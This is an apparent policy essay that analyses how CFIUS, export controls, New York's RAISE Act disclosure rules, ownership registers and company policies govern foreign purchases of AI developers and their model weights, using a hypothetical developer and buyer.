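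Reversing completed deals will also deter some harmless buyers. Investors in Chinese AI companies have warned that it could drive foreign money out of the sector, The Decoder reports. A Chinese founder who moves abroad for ordinary commercial reasons now has to consider that Beijing may cancel a future sale, and an investor who can't rely on a sale will offer less at the start. These effects are still predictions. The order dates only from April 2026, and the founders, who might have been expected to suffer most, got their company back along with more than $500 million of new investment.

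## Do the review rules reach a company whose main asset is model weights?

Suppose Marlow is an American AI developer with 60 employees, whose only really valuable asset is the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations. It rents its chips from a cloud company and sells access to the model to a few dozen businesses. Tessel, the foreign company that wanted to buy the camera maker Larkspur, now wants Marlow's model. It could buy Marlow, invest in it, hire away its staff, or pay for a copy of the weights. CFIUS has clear power over a purchase of Marlow but almost none over the sale of a copy, even though the copy alone would give Tessel the model.

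### Buying control

The rules in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* let CFIUS review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. This applies whatever the business makes, so it covers Marlow. Tessel could not avoid a review by keeping Marlow's American directors, because it would still have the power to replace them. It also could not avoid one by buying half the voting shares and promising not to vote them for ten years.

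Marlow doesn't need a product to count as an American business under these rules either. A start-up that has incorporated, registered a domain name, hired people and rented an office counts. A manufacturer that stopped production a week before the sale also counts if its staff, know-how and customer relationships pass to the buyer.

A foreign buyer can gain control with a small stake. In one example in the regulations, as govinfo reproduces them, a foreign company gains control by buying 9% of the votes and negotiating contract rights over important matters. An ordinary loan does not give the lender control, but a loan that lets the lender appoint most of the board and collect dividends can.

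A developer with no branch, staff or property in the United States is not an American business, even if it licenses technology to American customers and supports them remotely. CFIUS therefore could not review its sale, no matter how many Americans used its model.

### Buying a smaller stake

If Tessel buys 5% of Marlow and gets the right to send an observer to board meetings, it probably doesn't control the company. CFIUS can then review the investment only if Marlow makes critical technologies, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about American citizens.

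The stake must also bring some influence or access. According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, an investor meets this condition if it can see unpublished technical information, has a seat or an observer on the board, or can nominate a director. A say, other than through voting shares, in how the company uses its critical technology or sensitive data also counts. Tessel's observer meets this condition. But if Marlow has no critical technology, infrastructure role or sensitive data, Tessel could have the observer and read Marlow's private training notes without CFIUS having any power over the investment.

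eCFR's *Critical technologies* defines the term by referring to other lists and has no category for AI. Two of its entries matter most for a developer. One covers items on the Commerce Department's export control list that the department controls under international agreements or for regional stability. The other covers technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When Commerce adds items to these lists or removes them, it therefore also changes which investments a committee chaired by the Treasury can review.

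### The control on weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the export control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in three months at 40% of their top speed. The Bureau used the amount of computation as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

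The Bureau applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for two main reasons. It thought a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. It also thought weights were unusually easy to divert, because anyone can store and copy them with basic equipment. A person who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

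The rule had large exceptions. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere outside the most restricted destinations if they took certain security measures. A closed model weaker than the best open-weight model needed no licence, because anyone with bad intentions could download the better one. Customers could still use any model over the internet. But the rule also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a developer could not escape it by training in another country.

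Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 14 May, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The entry for weights nevertheless stayed on the list for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips removed it, effective 19 November, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The new rule describes the old one as having "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

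### What the removal did to filing duties

The Bureau had put its licensing policy for weights among its regional stability controls, so weights above the threshold appear to have counted as critical technology. If so, most foreign investors in a developer like Marlow would have had to file.

Under the test in the eCFR, an investor must file if the American company would need a licence to export its technology to that investor. The control on weights applied worldwide, so this was true of investors from almost every country. Only a few named licence exceptions remove the need to file, and the exception for companies from allied countries is not one of them. A Japanese company might therefore have been able to receive the weights without a licence, but it would still have had to file before buying a 5% stake in Marlow that came with an observer seat.

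On a literal reading, this duty lasted about 22 months, although the Bureau never enforced the licence requirement on which it was based. The duty may outlast the entry for a few deals, because the date of signing generally decides which list applies. A deal signed on 18 November 2026 would still fall under the old list if it closed in 2027. It is unclear whether CFIUS would penalise an investor who relied on the Bureau's promise not to enforce the rule.

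For newer deals, the removal has two effects on a developer whose only sensitive asset is its weights. Tessel no longer has to file before buying Marlow, but CFIUS can still review the purchase if it learns of it. CFIUS can no longer review the 5% stake at all. The second change could easily matter more to a company that depends on investment and may not be for sale.

### How a developer can come back under the rules

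The rules probably still cover large consumer developers because of their users' data. Identifiable information about a person's physical or mental health counts as sensitive personal data if the company has collected or held it for more than a million people within the previous year. Chatbot users ask about symptoms, medicines and depression, so a popular service that keeps conversations linked to email addresses could pass a million quickly. The count can combine categories of data. In an example from the regulations, a company with financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 meets the threshold.

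The rules also cover private messages between users, but only if the product's main purpose is to let people communicate with each other. A conversation with a chatbot therefore probably doesn't count, and the developer's status depends on what people talk about.

Marlow has no consumer users, so it may fall below the threshold of a million people. But if a hospital chain sends patient records through the model and Marlow keeps them, it could exceed the threshold without dealing with patients directly. A start-up below the threshold can also qualify if it has a demonstrated plan to collect data on that many people as part of its main product. The threshold doesn't apply to a company that tailors its product to an American defence or intelligence agency, though the company must still hold one of the listed kinds of data.

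User data makes a small foreign stake reviewable but seldom makes a filing mandatory. When user data is the only ground for review, the parties must file if a foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor and the investor is buying at least 25% of the developer. At a valuation of $400 billion, a 25% stake would cost $100 billion, so a government fund could invest tens of billions in a leading developer without having to file.

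Some developers also make other controlled technology. Renting or buying advanced chips doesn't make Marlow a producer of critical technology, but designing them can. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own AI chips with Broadcom. Chips above the export limits are subject to regional stability controls, so the filing duty would depend on where the investor is based. For example, a Chinese investor would need to file, while a Japanese one might not. Developers also write encryption software, much of which is on the control list, but the main licence exception for encryption also applies in the filing test, so this software often doesn't trigger a filing duty.

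| What the American developer has | Foreign purchase of control | 5% stake with a board observer | Must a private foreign investor file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights above the threshold, before 19 November 2026 | Reviewable | Reviewable | Apparently yes, in most cases |
| The same weights now, and nothing else sensitive | Reviewable | Not reviewable | No |
| Weights and health data on over a million people | Reviewable | Reviewable | No |
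| Weights and its own advanced chip designs | Reviewable | Reviewable | Depends on the investor's country |

The government could restore the earlier position by controlling weights again, for example under section 1758, since any technology controlled under that section is critical by definition. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models invoked the act that contains section 1758, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, but it came in an unpublished letter to one company. An investor could hardly be expected to know about such a letter, and it might not be enough to change a developer's status under the CFIUS rules.

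### An American buyer

CFIUS reviews a purchase only if the buyer is foreign or controlled by a foreigner. If an American-controlled hedge fund buys Marlow, the committee has no role, even if the fund plans to remove the model's safeguards and sell access to anyone who pays. HieFo, an American company, counted as foreign when it bought EMCORE's chip business because a foreigner controlled it.

Antitrust agencies receive advance notice of large mergers whatever the buyer's nationality, but they review them for harm to competition. A reckless buyer with no AI business might raise fewer antitrust concerns than a careful rival developer, because its purchase would leave the number of competing developers unchanged.

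This limit makes sense for a committee set up to address foreign influence. But if a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, a careless or malicious American owner could also cause great harm. American owners are subject to American courts and police, which makes some misuse easier to punish, but that helps less if the new owner publishes the weights or lets somebody steal them.

### Licensing the model and hiring the staff

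A buyer can get most of what it wants from a developer without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the AI start-up Inflection, along with most of its employees. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million. Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive, and its investors kept their shares.

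Google made a similar agreement with Character.AI, a chatbot developer, in August 2024. It hired the two founders and part of the research team, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model technology. Press reports put the price at $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its name, its users and the right to use its own models.

Both buyers were American, so CFIUS would have had no role even in an ordinary purchase. If Tessel offered Marlow the same kind of agreement, the committee would first have to decide whether Tessel was acquiring an American business. The regulations support arguments on both sides.

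Tessel could point out that licensing technology is not buying control. It could also open a new American office and invite Marlow's engineers to apply for jobs there. Under the regulations, CFIUS's powers over control do not cover an operation that a foreign company builds from scratch, and the company is expressly allowed to buy the technology it needs.

CFIUS could reply that Tessel had taken over a working business in pieces. In one example, an empty warehouse is not a business, but a warehouse with its staff, customer list, equipment and software is. In another, CFIUS can review a deal in which a foreign company takes over a manufacturer's facilities, customer lists, technology and staff by contract, without buying the manufacturer itself. If Tessel took Marlow's model, engineers and customers, the deal would look much like these examples. A deal for only the model and the 20 best engineers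 is harder to classify, particularly if Marlow carries on with the other 40 employees.

CFIUS also has power over arrangements designed to evade its review, but it would have to show that evasion was the purpose. Buyers may choose licences and job offers over an acquisition for other reasons, such as finishing quickly, avoiding the company's old debts, or staying clear of antitrust review. The contracts could be nearly identical whether or not the buyer intended to evade CFIUS.

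In the Microsoft case, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the team and the licence together were enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. CFIUS could similarly ask what the buyer will be able to do after the deal, but its published examples leave a foreign buyer a lot of room to dispute whether the rules apply.

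### Selling only the weights

Tessel's simplest choice is to pay Marlow for a copy of the weights. In a very similar example in the regulations, a foreign company buys only an American company's proprietary software, and CFIUS cannot review the deal because software alone is not a business. CFIUS can review the deal if the foreign company also buys the customer lists, advertising material, brand, trademarks and domain names.

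This distinction is reasonable for ordinary software, since a program without customers or support may be worth little. But a buyer with enough computing power can run the model from its weights without Marlow's brand or customers, so the items that bring the deal under review add almost nothing to the danger.

A financially healthy developer has a strong commercial reason not to sell its weights, because a buyer could use them to compete with it. The risk is greater if Marlow runs out of money, since its creditors might want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. CFIUS could review a foreign purchase of the whole company, even one that had stopped operating but whose key employees were ready to return, but it probably could not review a purchase of the weights alone. A foreign lender that had accepted the weights as security for a loan might also get them without review.

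Export controls were supposed to cover this case. Under the 2025 entry for weights, Marlow would have needed a licence to send the file to Tessel unless an exception applied. That entry has gone, but Marlow still needs a licence if Tessel is on a restricted list or if Marlow knows of certain forbidden uses, such as some military ones. It may not need one for an unlisted buyer with a plausible commercial purpose. The government could send Marlow a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but it would have to learn about the sale before Marlow transferred the file.

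### British powers over assets

In Britain, ministers can review the sale or licence of an asset by itself. The National Security and Investment Act covers land, physical goods, and ideas, information or techniques with economic value, including software and algorithms. A buyer gains control of an asset by getting the right to use it, or to use it more than before. If Marlow were British, a licence to run its weights would almost certainly qualify, even if Marlow kept the original and could license it to others. The buyer's nationality would not matter, so the rules would also cover a licence to a British hedge fund.

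The best example is the University of Manchester licence that the government blocked in July 2022. It would have let a Chinese company use two designs without buying any part of the university, hiring its staff or taking over its customers.

The American regulations give a similar example, in which a manufacturer of armoured personnel carriers licenses a foreign company to build vehicles with its technology. CFIUS has no power to review that agreement as a purchase of control, so it could not have stopped the Manchester licence on similar facts. American officials would have had to rely on export controls, which apply only if the technology, the recipient or the use requires an export licence.

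The British power is much weaker in practice because nobody has to report an asset deal. The Manchester review began only after a voluntary notification. If a British developer quietly licensed its weights to a foreign company, ministers could later order the recipient to delete them, within the usual time limits, but the recipient might already have made other copies. The government has also said it expects to review asset deals less often than company purchases.

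### How nuclear plants and banks change hands

In some American industries, any new controller, American or foreign, needs official approval. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may transfer control of a nuclear licence, directly or through the sale of a parent company, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. The Commission checks whether the new owner can run the plant safely, pay for it, and eventually dismantle it, even when the staff and equipment stay the same. In 2021, the Commission took about nine months to approve the energy company Exelon's plan to split off its nuclear plants into a new company, Constellation.

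Bank acquisitions are subject to a similar rule. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, a person who wants to acquire control of an insured bank must normally give the regulator 60 days' notice. A stake of 25% of the votes counts as control, and regulators often presume control from 10%. The regulator reviews the buyer's finances, competence, experience and integrity, and can object on any of these grounds. If it doesn't object within the notice period, which it can extend, the purchase can go ahead. Companies that want to own banks generally need express approval under a separate law.

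Neither system requires officials to guess which buyers are suspicious enough to examine, because every new controller goes through the same check. The number of cases is also manageable. A similar rule for AI might cover a dozen or so developers, so officials could spend weeks on a single buyer without holding up hundreds of others.

### What a similar rule for AI would need

Nuclear and bank regulators can attach conditions to the licences and charters that reactors and banks already need. American developers need no general licence to train or run a model, so Congress would have to create one or impose a duty on developers above some threshold. It could borrow from the definition of large frontier developers in New York's disclosure law.

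Congress would also need a definition of control that fits AI companies. A supplier of computing power might influence a developer through its contract without owning any shares. A founder might hold special voting rights, and a non-profit body might choose the directors. A rule based only on the percentage of shares owned would miss much of this.

A rule about shareholders would still let Marlow sell a copy of its weights. In the nuclear industry, the Commission also decides who may hold enriched uranium, and a plant can ship it only to somebody authorised to receive it. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to get the agency's consent before giving a complete copy of its most capable closed weights to anyone outside the company. It might need an exemption for cloud companies that store the weights for the developer, so that the agency would not have to approve routine moves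 between data centres.

Licence-and-hire deals would be harder to cover. Officials could require notice when a buyer licenses a company's model and hires, say, a quarter of its research staff within a year. But requiring consent for individual job changes would trap employees at their companies, so some know-how would still move freely, as it does between nuclear plants and between banks.

Deciding who is fit to own a frontier developer might be the hardest part. A bank regulator can study a buyer's debts and past conduct, and a nuclear regulator has decades of experience with plant operators. An AI agency could check whether a buyer can protect the weights, who owns the buyer, and whether it will keep the model's safeguards and testing programme. But experts disagree about how much testing is enough, so two capable officials might well reach different decisions about the same buyer.

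### The case against a consent rule

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so a developer's main asset could lose much of its value during a nine-month review of the buyer. Engineers might leave during the wait, and a company short of money might not survive it. Bank regulators can act immediately when a bank is about to fail. An AI rule would need a similar emergency procedure, and firm deadlines for ordinary cases.

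A more serious objection is that officials who decide who may own the most capable models could favour political allies or demand unrelated concessions in return for approval. This danger grows as models become more capable, because control over who owns them could itself become a source of political power. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Anthropic's models in June without publishing its order or asking other departments to review it. A permanent power over ownership would give officials more chances to act this way.

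Congress could require published reasons, quick court appeals, and a decision by several people from both parties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five seats, and one party can hold no more than three. This offers some protection, but President Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025, so a commission's structure doesn't guarantee its independence.

Investors would probably want better terms to make up for the extra uncertainty. In Eichenauer and Wang's study, screening reduced the number of deals, but not among European investors, who were mostly exempt. A rule requiring consent for every buyer would exempt no one. An American fund that now expects to sell its stake to the highest bidder might offer less at the start, because officials could reject that bidder. Smaller developers would suffer most, since they are more likely to need a sale. Training a leading model is so expensive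 that even a modest loss of capital could help the few companies that can pay for it themselves.

Eichenauer and Wang studied sectors with many buyers and sellers, so we can't use their estimate to predict how much a rule for a dozen very large developers would cost. Congress could also limit the harm by requiring consent only for control or a full copy of the weights, not for ordinary stakes. Under that rule, the loss of capital seems a weaker objection than the danger of political abuse. The rule would not address a developer whose existing owners become reckless, because no new controller would have to apply for consent.

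### Developers' own brakes

Some developers have made themselves harder to take over. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and designed it to choose a majority of the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh a stated public purpose against a higher bid.

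These arrangements could stop a buyer from gaining control just by buying shares. But they depend on people inside the company, and Anthropic has disclosed that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. A board that can reject a takeover can usually also license the model, so Tessel might still get the weights by persuading the directors.

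## What must AI developers and their customers disclose about their owners?

From 1 January 2027, the largest AI developers will have to tell New York State who their owners are, though no American agency decides who is fit to own one. The duty comes from section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also requires developers to report serious safety incidents.

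### New York's disclosure statement

Section 1428 applies to "large frontier developers". According to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), these are companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer must file if it develops, deploys or operates such a model even partly in New York, even if its headquarters are in California. OpenAI and Anthropic must both register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California's law on frontier models has no such requirement, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

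Marlow, the 60-person developer that Tessel wants to buy, trained its model with twice the threshold amount of computation. It still wouldn't have to file, because it sells to only a few dozen businesses and presumably earns far less than $500 million. If Tessel bought Marlow, Tessel's revenue would apparently count too, since a controlling company is an affiliate. If that revenue were large enough, Marlow would have to name Tessel as its owner, but only after the sale.

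Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list in its statement everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so at any time in the previous five years. An investor therefore can't stay off the list by selling down to 4.9% the day before the developer files. The list of former owners could also help investigators, because a large investor may have seen technical information before it sold its stake.

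The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. Section 1428 doesn't specify how many days the developer has to renew after such a change. It also gives officials no power to refuse an owner. If a developer reported that a notorious arms dealer had bought 30% of its shares, the state office that receives the statements could alert federal agencies, but it could not use section 1428 to block or reverse the purchase.

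After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, or $365,000 for a full year. The state's Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, counts a missing disclosure statement among those violations. Even $3 million is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the reputational damage of hiding an owner from the state might worry a developer more.

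It is unclear how much of this the public will see. The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports from public-records requests but has no similar exemption for lists of owners. A journalist could therefore request those lists, though the office might refuse on other grounds.

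The section is weakest when a developer sells a model but not the company itself. Under an early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, a buyer who acquired all the rights to a model would have taken on the developer's duties. The enacted definitions have no such clause and define a developer as whoever trained the model, so a company that buys the weights and runs them unchanged may have nothing to file. The seller must renew its statement when ownership of the model passes, but the section lists only the seller's own names, addresses and shareholders. The new statement need not identify the buyer unless the office asks for more.

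### An investor behind a fund

The act does not define "beneficially own," and the definition matters when investors hold their shares through a fund. In a hypothetical case, Marlow has grown past $500 million in revenue and is still private. Alder, an investment fund, owns 12% of it, and Alder's manager decides how to vote the shares and when to sell them.

Alder owns 12% of Marlow. Tessel supplied half of Alder's money, so it indirectly holds 6% of Marlow. A pension fund supplied another 30%, so it indirectly holds 3.6%, and it owns a further 2% directly. The shareholder who worried CFIUS in the camera deal owns a quarter of Tessel, and so indirectly holds 1.5% of Marlow.

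| Who | Connection to Marlow | On the list if ownership means power to vote or sell? | On the list if it means a share of the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's manager | Votes 12% | Yes | No |
| Tessel | 6% of the value, no votes | No | Yes |
| Pension fund | 5.6% of the value, votes 2% | No | Yes |
| Tessel's main shareholder | 1.5% of the value, no votes | No | No |

Federal securities rules define an owner by the power to vote or sell shares, and New York may well do the same. Marlow would then have to list the manager but not Tessel. That makes sense if the state wants to know who can give Marlow orders, but a passive investor who supplied half the money may still have influence. Under either definition, the person who most concerned the authorities in the camera deal is too far up the ownership chain to be listed.

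The office can fix part of this problem without a new law, because it decides what information the statement must contain. It could ask for every company and fund between the developer and the people at the top of its ownership chain, as CFIUS does in a full notice. So far, investors can rely only on the 5% threshold in the statute.

### What changes when a developer lists its shares

A developer may have to name almost no owners once its shares are publicly traded. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it has to name only those who own 50% or more, and it doesn't have to name former owners. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a step towards a listing. In 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. At that valuation, Anthropic would have to report stakes of about $48 billion or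 more while private, but only those of about $480 billion or more once listed. Very few listed companies of that size have an owner with such a large share.

The higher threshold does less harm than it seems to, because federal rules also require disclosure. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report with the SEC, normally within five business days. An investor who wants to influence the company must disclose the source of its money, its plans, and any agreements with others about the shares. Investors who act together count as one. Passive investors can use a shorter form, and some get more time.

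So the public may learn more about large shareholders after a listing than before it. The duty to disclose falls on the investor, who knows the truth, as well as on the developer, who may not. But these rules cover voting power and the power to sell shares, so they would not reveal Tessel's money in Alder. New York's act does not settle whether a "fifty percent or greater interest" refers to votes or shares, so it is unclear how the threshold applies to founders such as Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes with a much smaller part of its shares.

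Like New York, the SEC collects this information without approving the buyer. It does this to protect other investors, who want to know if somebody is building up a stake.

### The forms that defence contractors fill in

American companies that handle classified information have to report much more about foreign influence. On Standard Form 328, a contractor must disclose any foreign person who directly or indirectly owns 5% or more of a class of its shares, or who can influence the choice of its directors, even without owning shares. It must also disclose foreign directors and senior managers, contracts with foreigners and debts to them, and any single foreign source of 5% or more of its revenue. If nominees or brokers hold 10% or more of its voting shares without identifying the real owners, it must report that too.

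If Marlow had a classified contract, it would have to report on the form any loan from Tessel and any agreement that let Tessel choose a director. It doesn't have to disclose either in the New York statement.

The government can also act on what it learns by withholding or suspending a contractor's clearance until the company has dealt with the foreign influence, for example by having American citizens with clearances vote the foreign owner's shares. A contractor must notify the government when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, which gives officials time to object before the buyer sees anything secret. This works because contractors need the clearance to keep their business, but New York has no comparable leverage over AI developers.

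The form also has a gap, because it was designed to identify foreign interests. If an American hedge fund bought all of Marlow, the company would have very little to report on the form. New York's list would at least include the fund, because it covers owners of any nationality.

### The federal register of owners

Suppose now that Tessel buys its 6% through a new Delaware company, TLX. Marlow doesn't know who is behind TLX, so it names TLX in its New York statement. Officials then have to find out who owns TLX. In the Corporate Transparency Act, Congress told the Treasury to build a register for this purpose, covering anyone who held at least 25% of a company or had substantial control over it. Officials and banks could use the register, but it was not public.

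In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the reporting requirement. *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the exemption removed more than 99% of the companies that had been required to report. The Treasury had expected about 32.6 million companies to file. After the exemption, it expected about 20,000 in the first year. The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it, so TLX would be exempt even if Tessel owned all of it.

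In most cases, state records won't supply the missing ownership information. Most states collect the names of a corporation's officers or directors, but not its shareholders. For limited liability companies, the other common type, 30 states require the names of members or managers, but a manager may not own any of the company. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to address the risks from the exemption, but the Treasury disagreed.

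The Treasury reasonably wanted to spare legitimate businesses the paperwork. Nearly all of the 32.6 million companies were harmless, so the register collected personal details from an enormous number of small firms to catch a few criminals. If the duty covered only companies that buy large stakes in sensitive technology, there would be far fewer forms, and a much larger share of the companies filing them would be those the register is meant to catch.

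The register would not have named the owners of the leading AI developers, because Congress had already exempted listed companies, as well as companies with more than 20 full-time employees, an American office and over $5 million in annual receipts. Even Marlow might have been exempt. The lost information concerns the owners of small holding companies, which can be among a developer's shareholders or customers.

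Banks still have to find out who owns the companies that open accounts with them, so an investigator with legal authority could learn about TLX's owners from its bank, though Marlow can't. But the government has been relaxing this duty as well. In November 2026 the Treasury proposed to make permanent an order that lets banks collect the information less often, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm welcomes the change because, in its view, asking the same customer the same questions for each new account achieves little.

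### Customers with a restricted owner

Developers and chipmakers also have reason to ask who owns their customers. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods or technology. For years, these restrictions didn't apply to a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries unless the department listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until officials noticed.

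The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to end this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The restrictions on listed companies now automatically apply to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another is covered, even if the two owners are unrelated.

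The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. In the Bureau's example, Company C is restricted because two listed companies own 35% and 15% of it, which add up to half. Company D is also restricted because Company C owns half of it, even though the two listed companies' combined share of Company D's value is only 25%.

The rule depends on ownership rather than control, so it would not automatically apply to a customer that was 49% owned by a listed company, even if that company chose the whole board. The Bureau treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a "red flag", which means the exporter should investigate further. The rule does not cover American companies, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. A listed company's wholly owned subsidiary in Delaware could buy the goods without a licence under this rule, though it would need one to send them abroad to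 its parent. Since March 2025, such a subsidiary has not had to report its owners to the federal register.

An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake in its customer, but not how large, must find out, apply for a licence or find an exception that fits. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake is no defence. The Bureau expected the main part of the rule to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year. Most of the cost would come from checking the owners of all the other foreign customers, and nearly all of these checks would find no problem. The Bureau argued that exporters should already be making such checks, because the Treasury has long applied a similar 50% test to its financial sanctions. Some exporters may drop customers whose ownership is hard to trace.

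The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau suspended it on 10 November 2025, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce in which China suspended new export controls on rare earth minerals. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), but on that day the Bureau extended it to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the rule is unchanged and will take effect again after that date unless the Bureau acts again.

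A government that trades away a rule in this way probably considers it useful but not essential, and exporters do not know whether they will need their new ownership checks in five weeks. If Marlow wanted to send its weights to a listed Chinese firm's wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, the ownership alone would not require a licence today, but it probably would from 11 January if the rule returned. Marlow would need a licence now if it knew that the subsidiary would pass the weights to its parent.

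### Anthropic's rule for its own customers

A developer can be stricter than the law. Anthropic already barred use of its services from certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies or authorities in those countries, wherever the organisations operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifically includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. A commentator quoted by TRT World said no major American AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before.

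Anthropic gave two main reasons for banning companies based on who controls them: Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers want, and such companies could use distillation to build competing models. The Financial Times reported that the ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

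The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule applies its 50% test to owners on a list of companies the department has some specific reason to distrust, while Anthropic's test covers every company that is majority-owned from a given country. Anthropic will therefore refuse many more harmless customers, but its test also closes a gap by covering subsidiaries in the United States. If a Chinese firm on the Commerce Department's list and a Singaporean firm each own half of a joint venture, the Affiliates Rule covers the venture. Anthropic's test does not, because it requires more than 50%, although Anthropic could still refuse the venture if it thought the Chinese side was in control.

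A change of ownership can make a company ineligible as a customer even if its business stays the same. Manus, whose agent has used Claude, belonged to Meta until the summer of 2026. Tencent is now its largest shareholder. Its founders and product are the same, but Anthropic's terms bar it as a customer if Chinese companies together own more than half of it.

Anthropic has to enforce this rule without a government's powers. It can refuse service and close accounts, but it can't demand a foreign company's share register or punish anyone for a false answer. Someone who wants to evade the rule can pay through a reseller or sign up as an individual. Large, well-known companies will be the easiest to keep out, but they may not be the most willing to lie.

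### Influence without shares

It is sensible to start with ownership, because a person who holds most of a developer's votes can replace its directors and so can usually get hold of the weights. Ownership stakes are also easier to check than intentions. But a developer can owe money, computing power or favours to people who own little or none of the company, and ownership disclosures may not reveal them.

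| Who has influence | New York statement from a private developer | Standard Form 328, if the developer has a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder with 6% | Yes | Yes, if foreign |
| Shareholder with 4% and a contractual veto | No | Yes, if foreign |
| Owner hidden behind a nominee | Required, but the developer may not know | The nominee holding, if 10% or more of the votes |
| Lender | No | Yes, if foreign |
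| Cloud supplier | No | Yes, if foreign |

Investors can fairly easily avoid a percentage threshold through side agreements. Three investors with 4% each would all stay below New York's 5% threshold, even if they had promised to vote together. The act's definition of a person includes a group of people acting in concert, so the state could argue that the three count as one owner with 12%. But the state would first have to learn about the promise, which section 1428 does not require the investors to disclose.

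The same problem arises with a nominee, someone who holds shares on paper for somebody else. New York requires the real owner's name, but the fines apply to the developer, not to a nominee who deceives it. An honest developer can do little more than ask its shareholders and report their answers. If investigators later discover the truth, the false answer may help them show that someone meant to deceive.

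Lenders can gain influence over a company without any change to its share register, as Kateeva's Chinese investors did through a loan agreement. A developer's lender might have the right to approve large contracts, or to seize the weights if the company can't repay the loan. Customers' share registers also leave out loans, so Megaspeed's would not show the money it reportedly borrowed from Alibaba.

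Cloud suppliers may have the most influence over an AI developer, which can't train or run its models without their chips. They may also store copies of the weights. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it and had a separate contract to use its models and other technology until 2032. A list of owners would show Microsoft's stake but omit the contract, even though Microsoft's access to the technology came from the contract and not from the shares.

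New York's office could ask about all of these by adding a few questions from the defence contractors' form, without the word "foreign". Only a handful of companies would have to answer, and the questions would not delay any investment, so harmless investors would lose little beyond some privacy. The office would need to keep the answers confidential, because a list of everyone who stores or can claim a copy of the weights would be very useful to a thief.

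## How can a developer tell that its model has been copied?

Marlow, the 60-person developer, notices a cheap new AI service whose answers sound much like its own model's. The service might be running a stolen copy of Marlow's weights. Or its owner might have trained a separate model on answers bought from Marlow, or the two models might sound alike because both learned from the same websites. To find out, Marlow can check its logs for signs that someone transferred the weights out, compare the suspect model with its own, and search its customer accounts for anyone who collected answers in bulk. Any of these checks can miss a real copy or implicate an innocent company.

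### Did the file leave?

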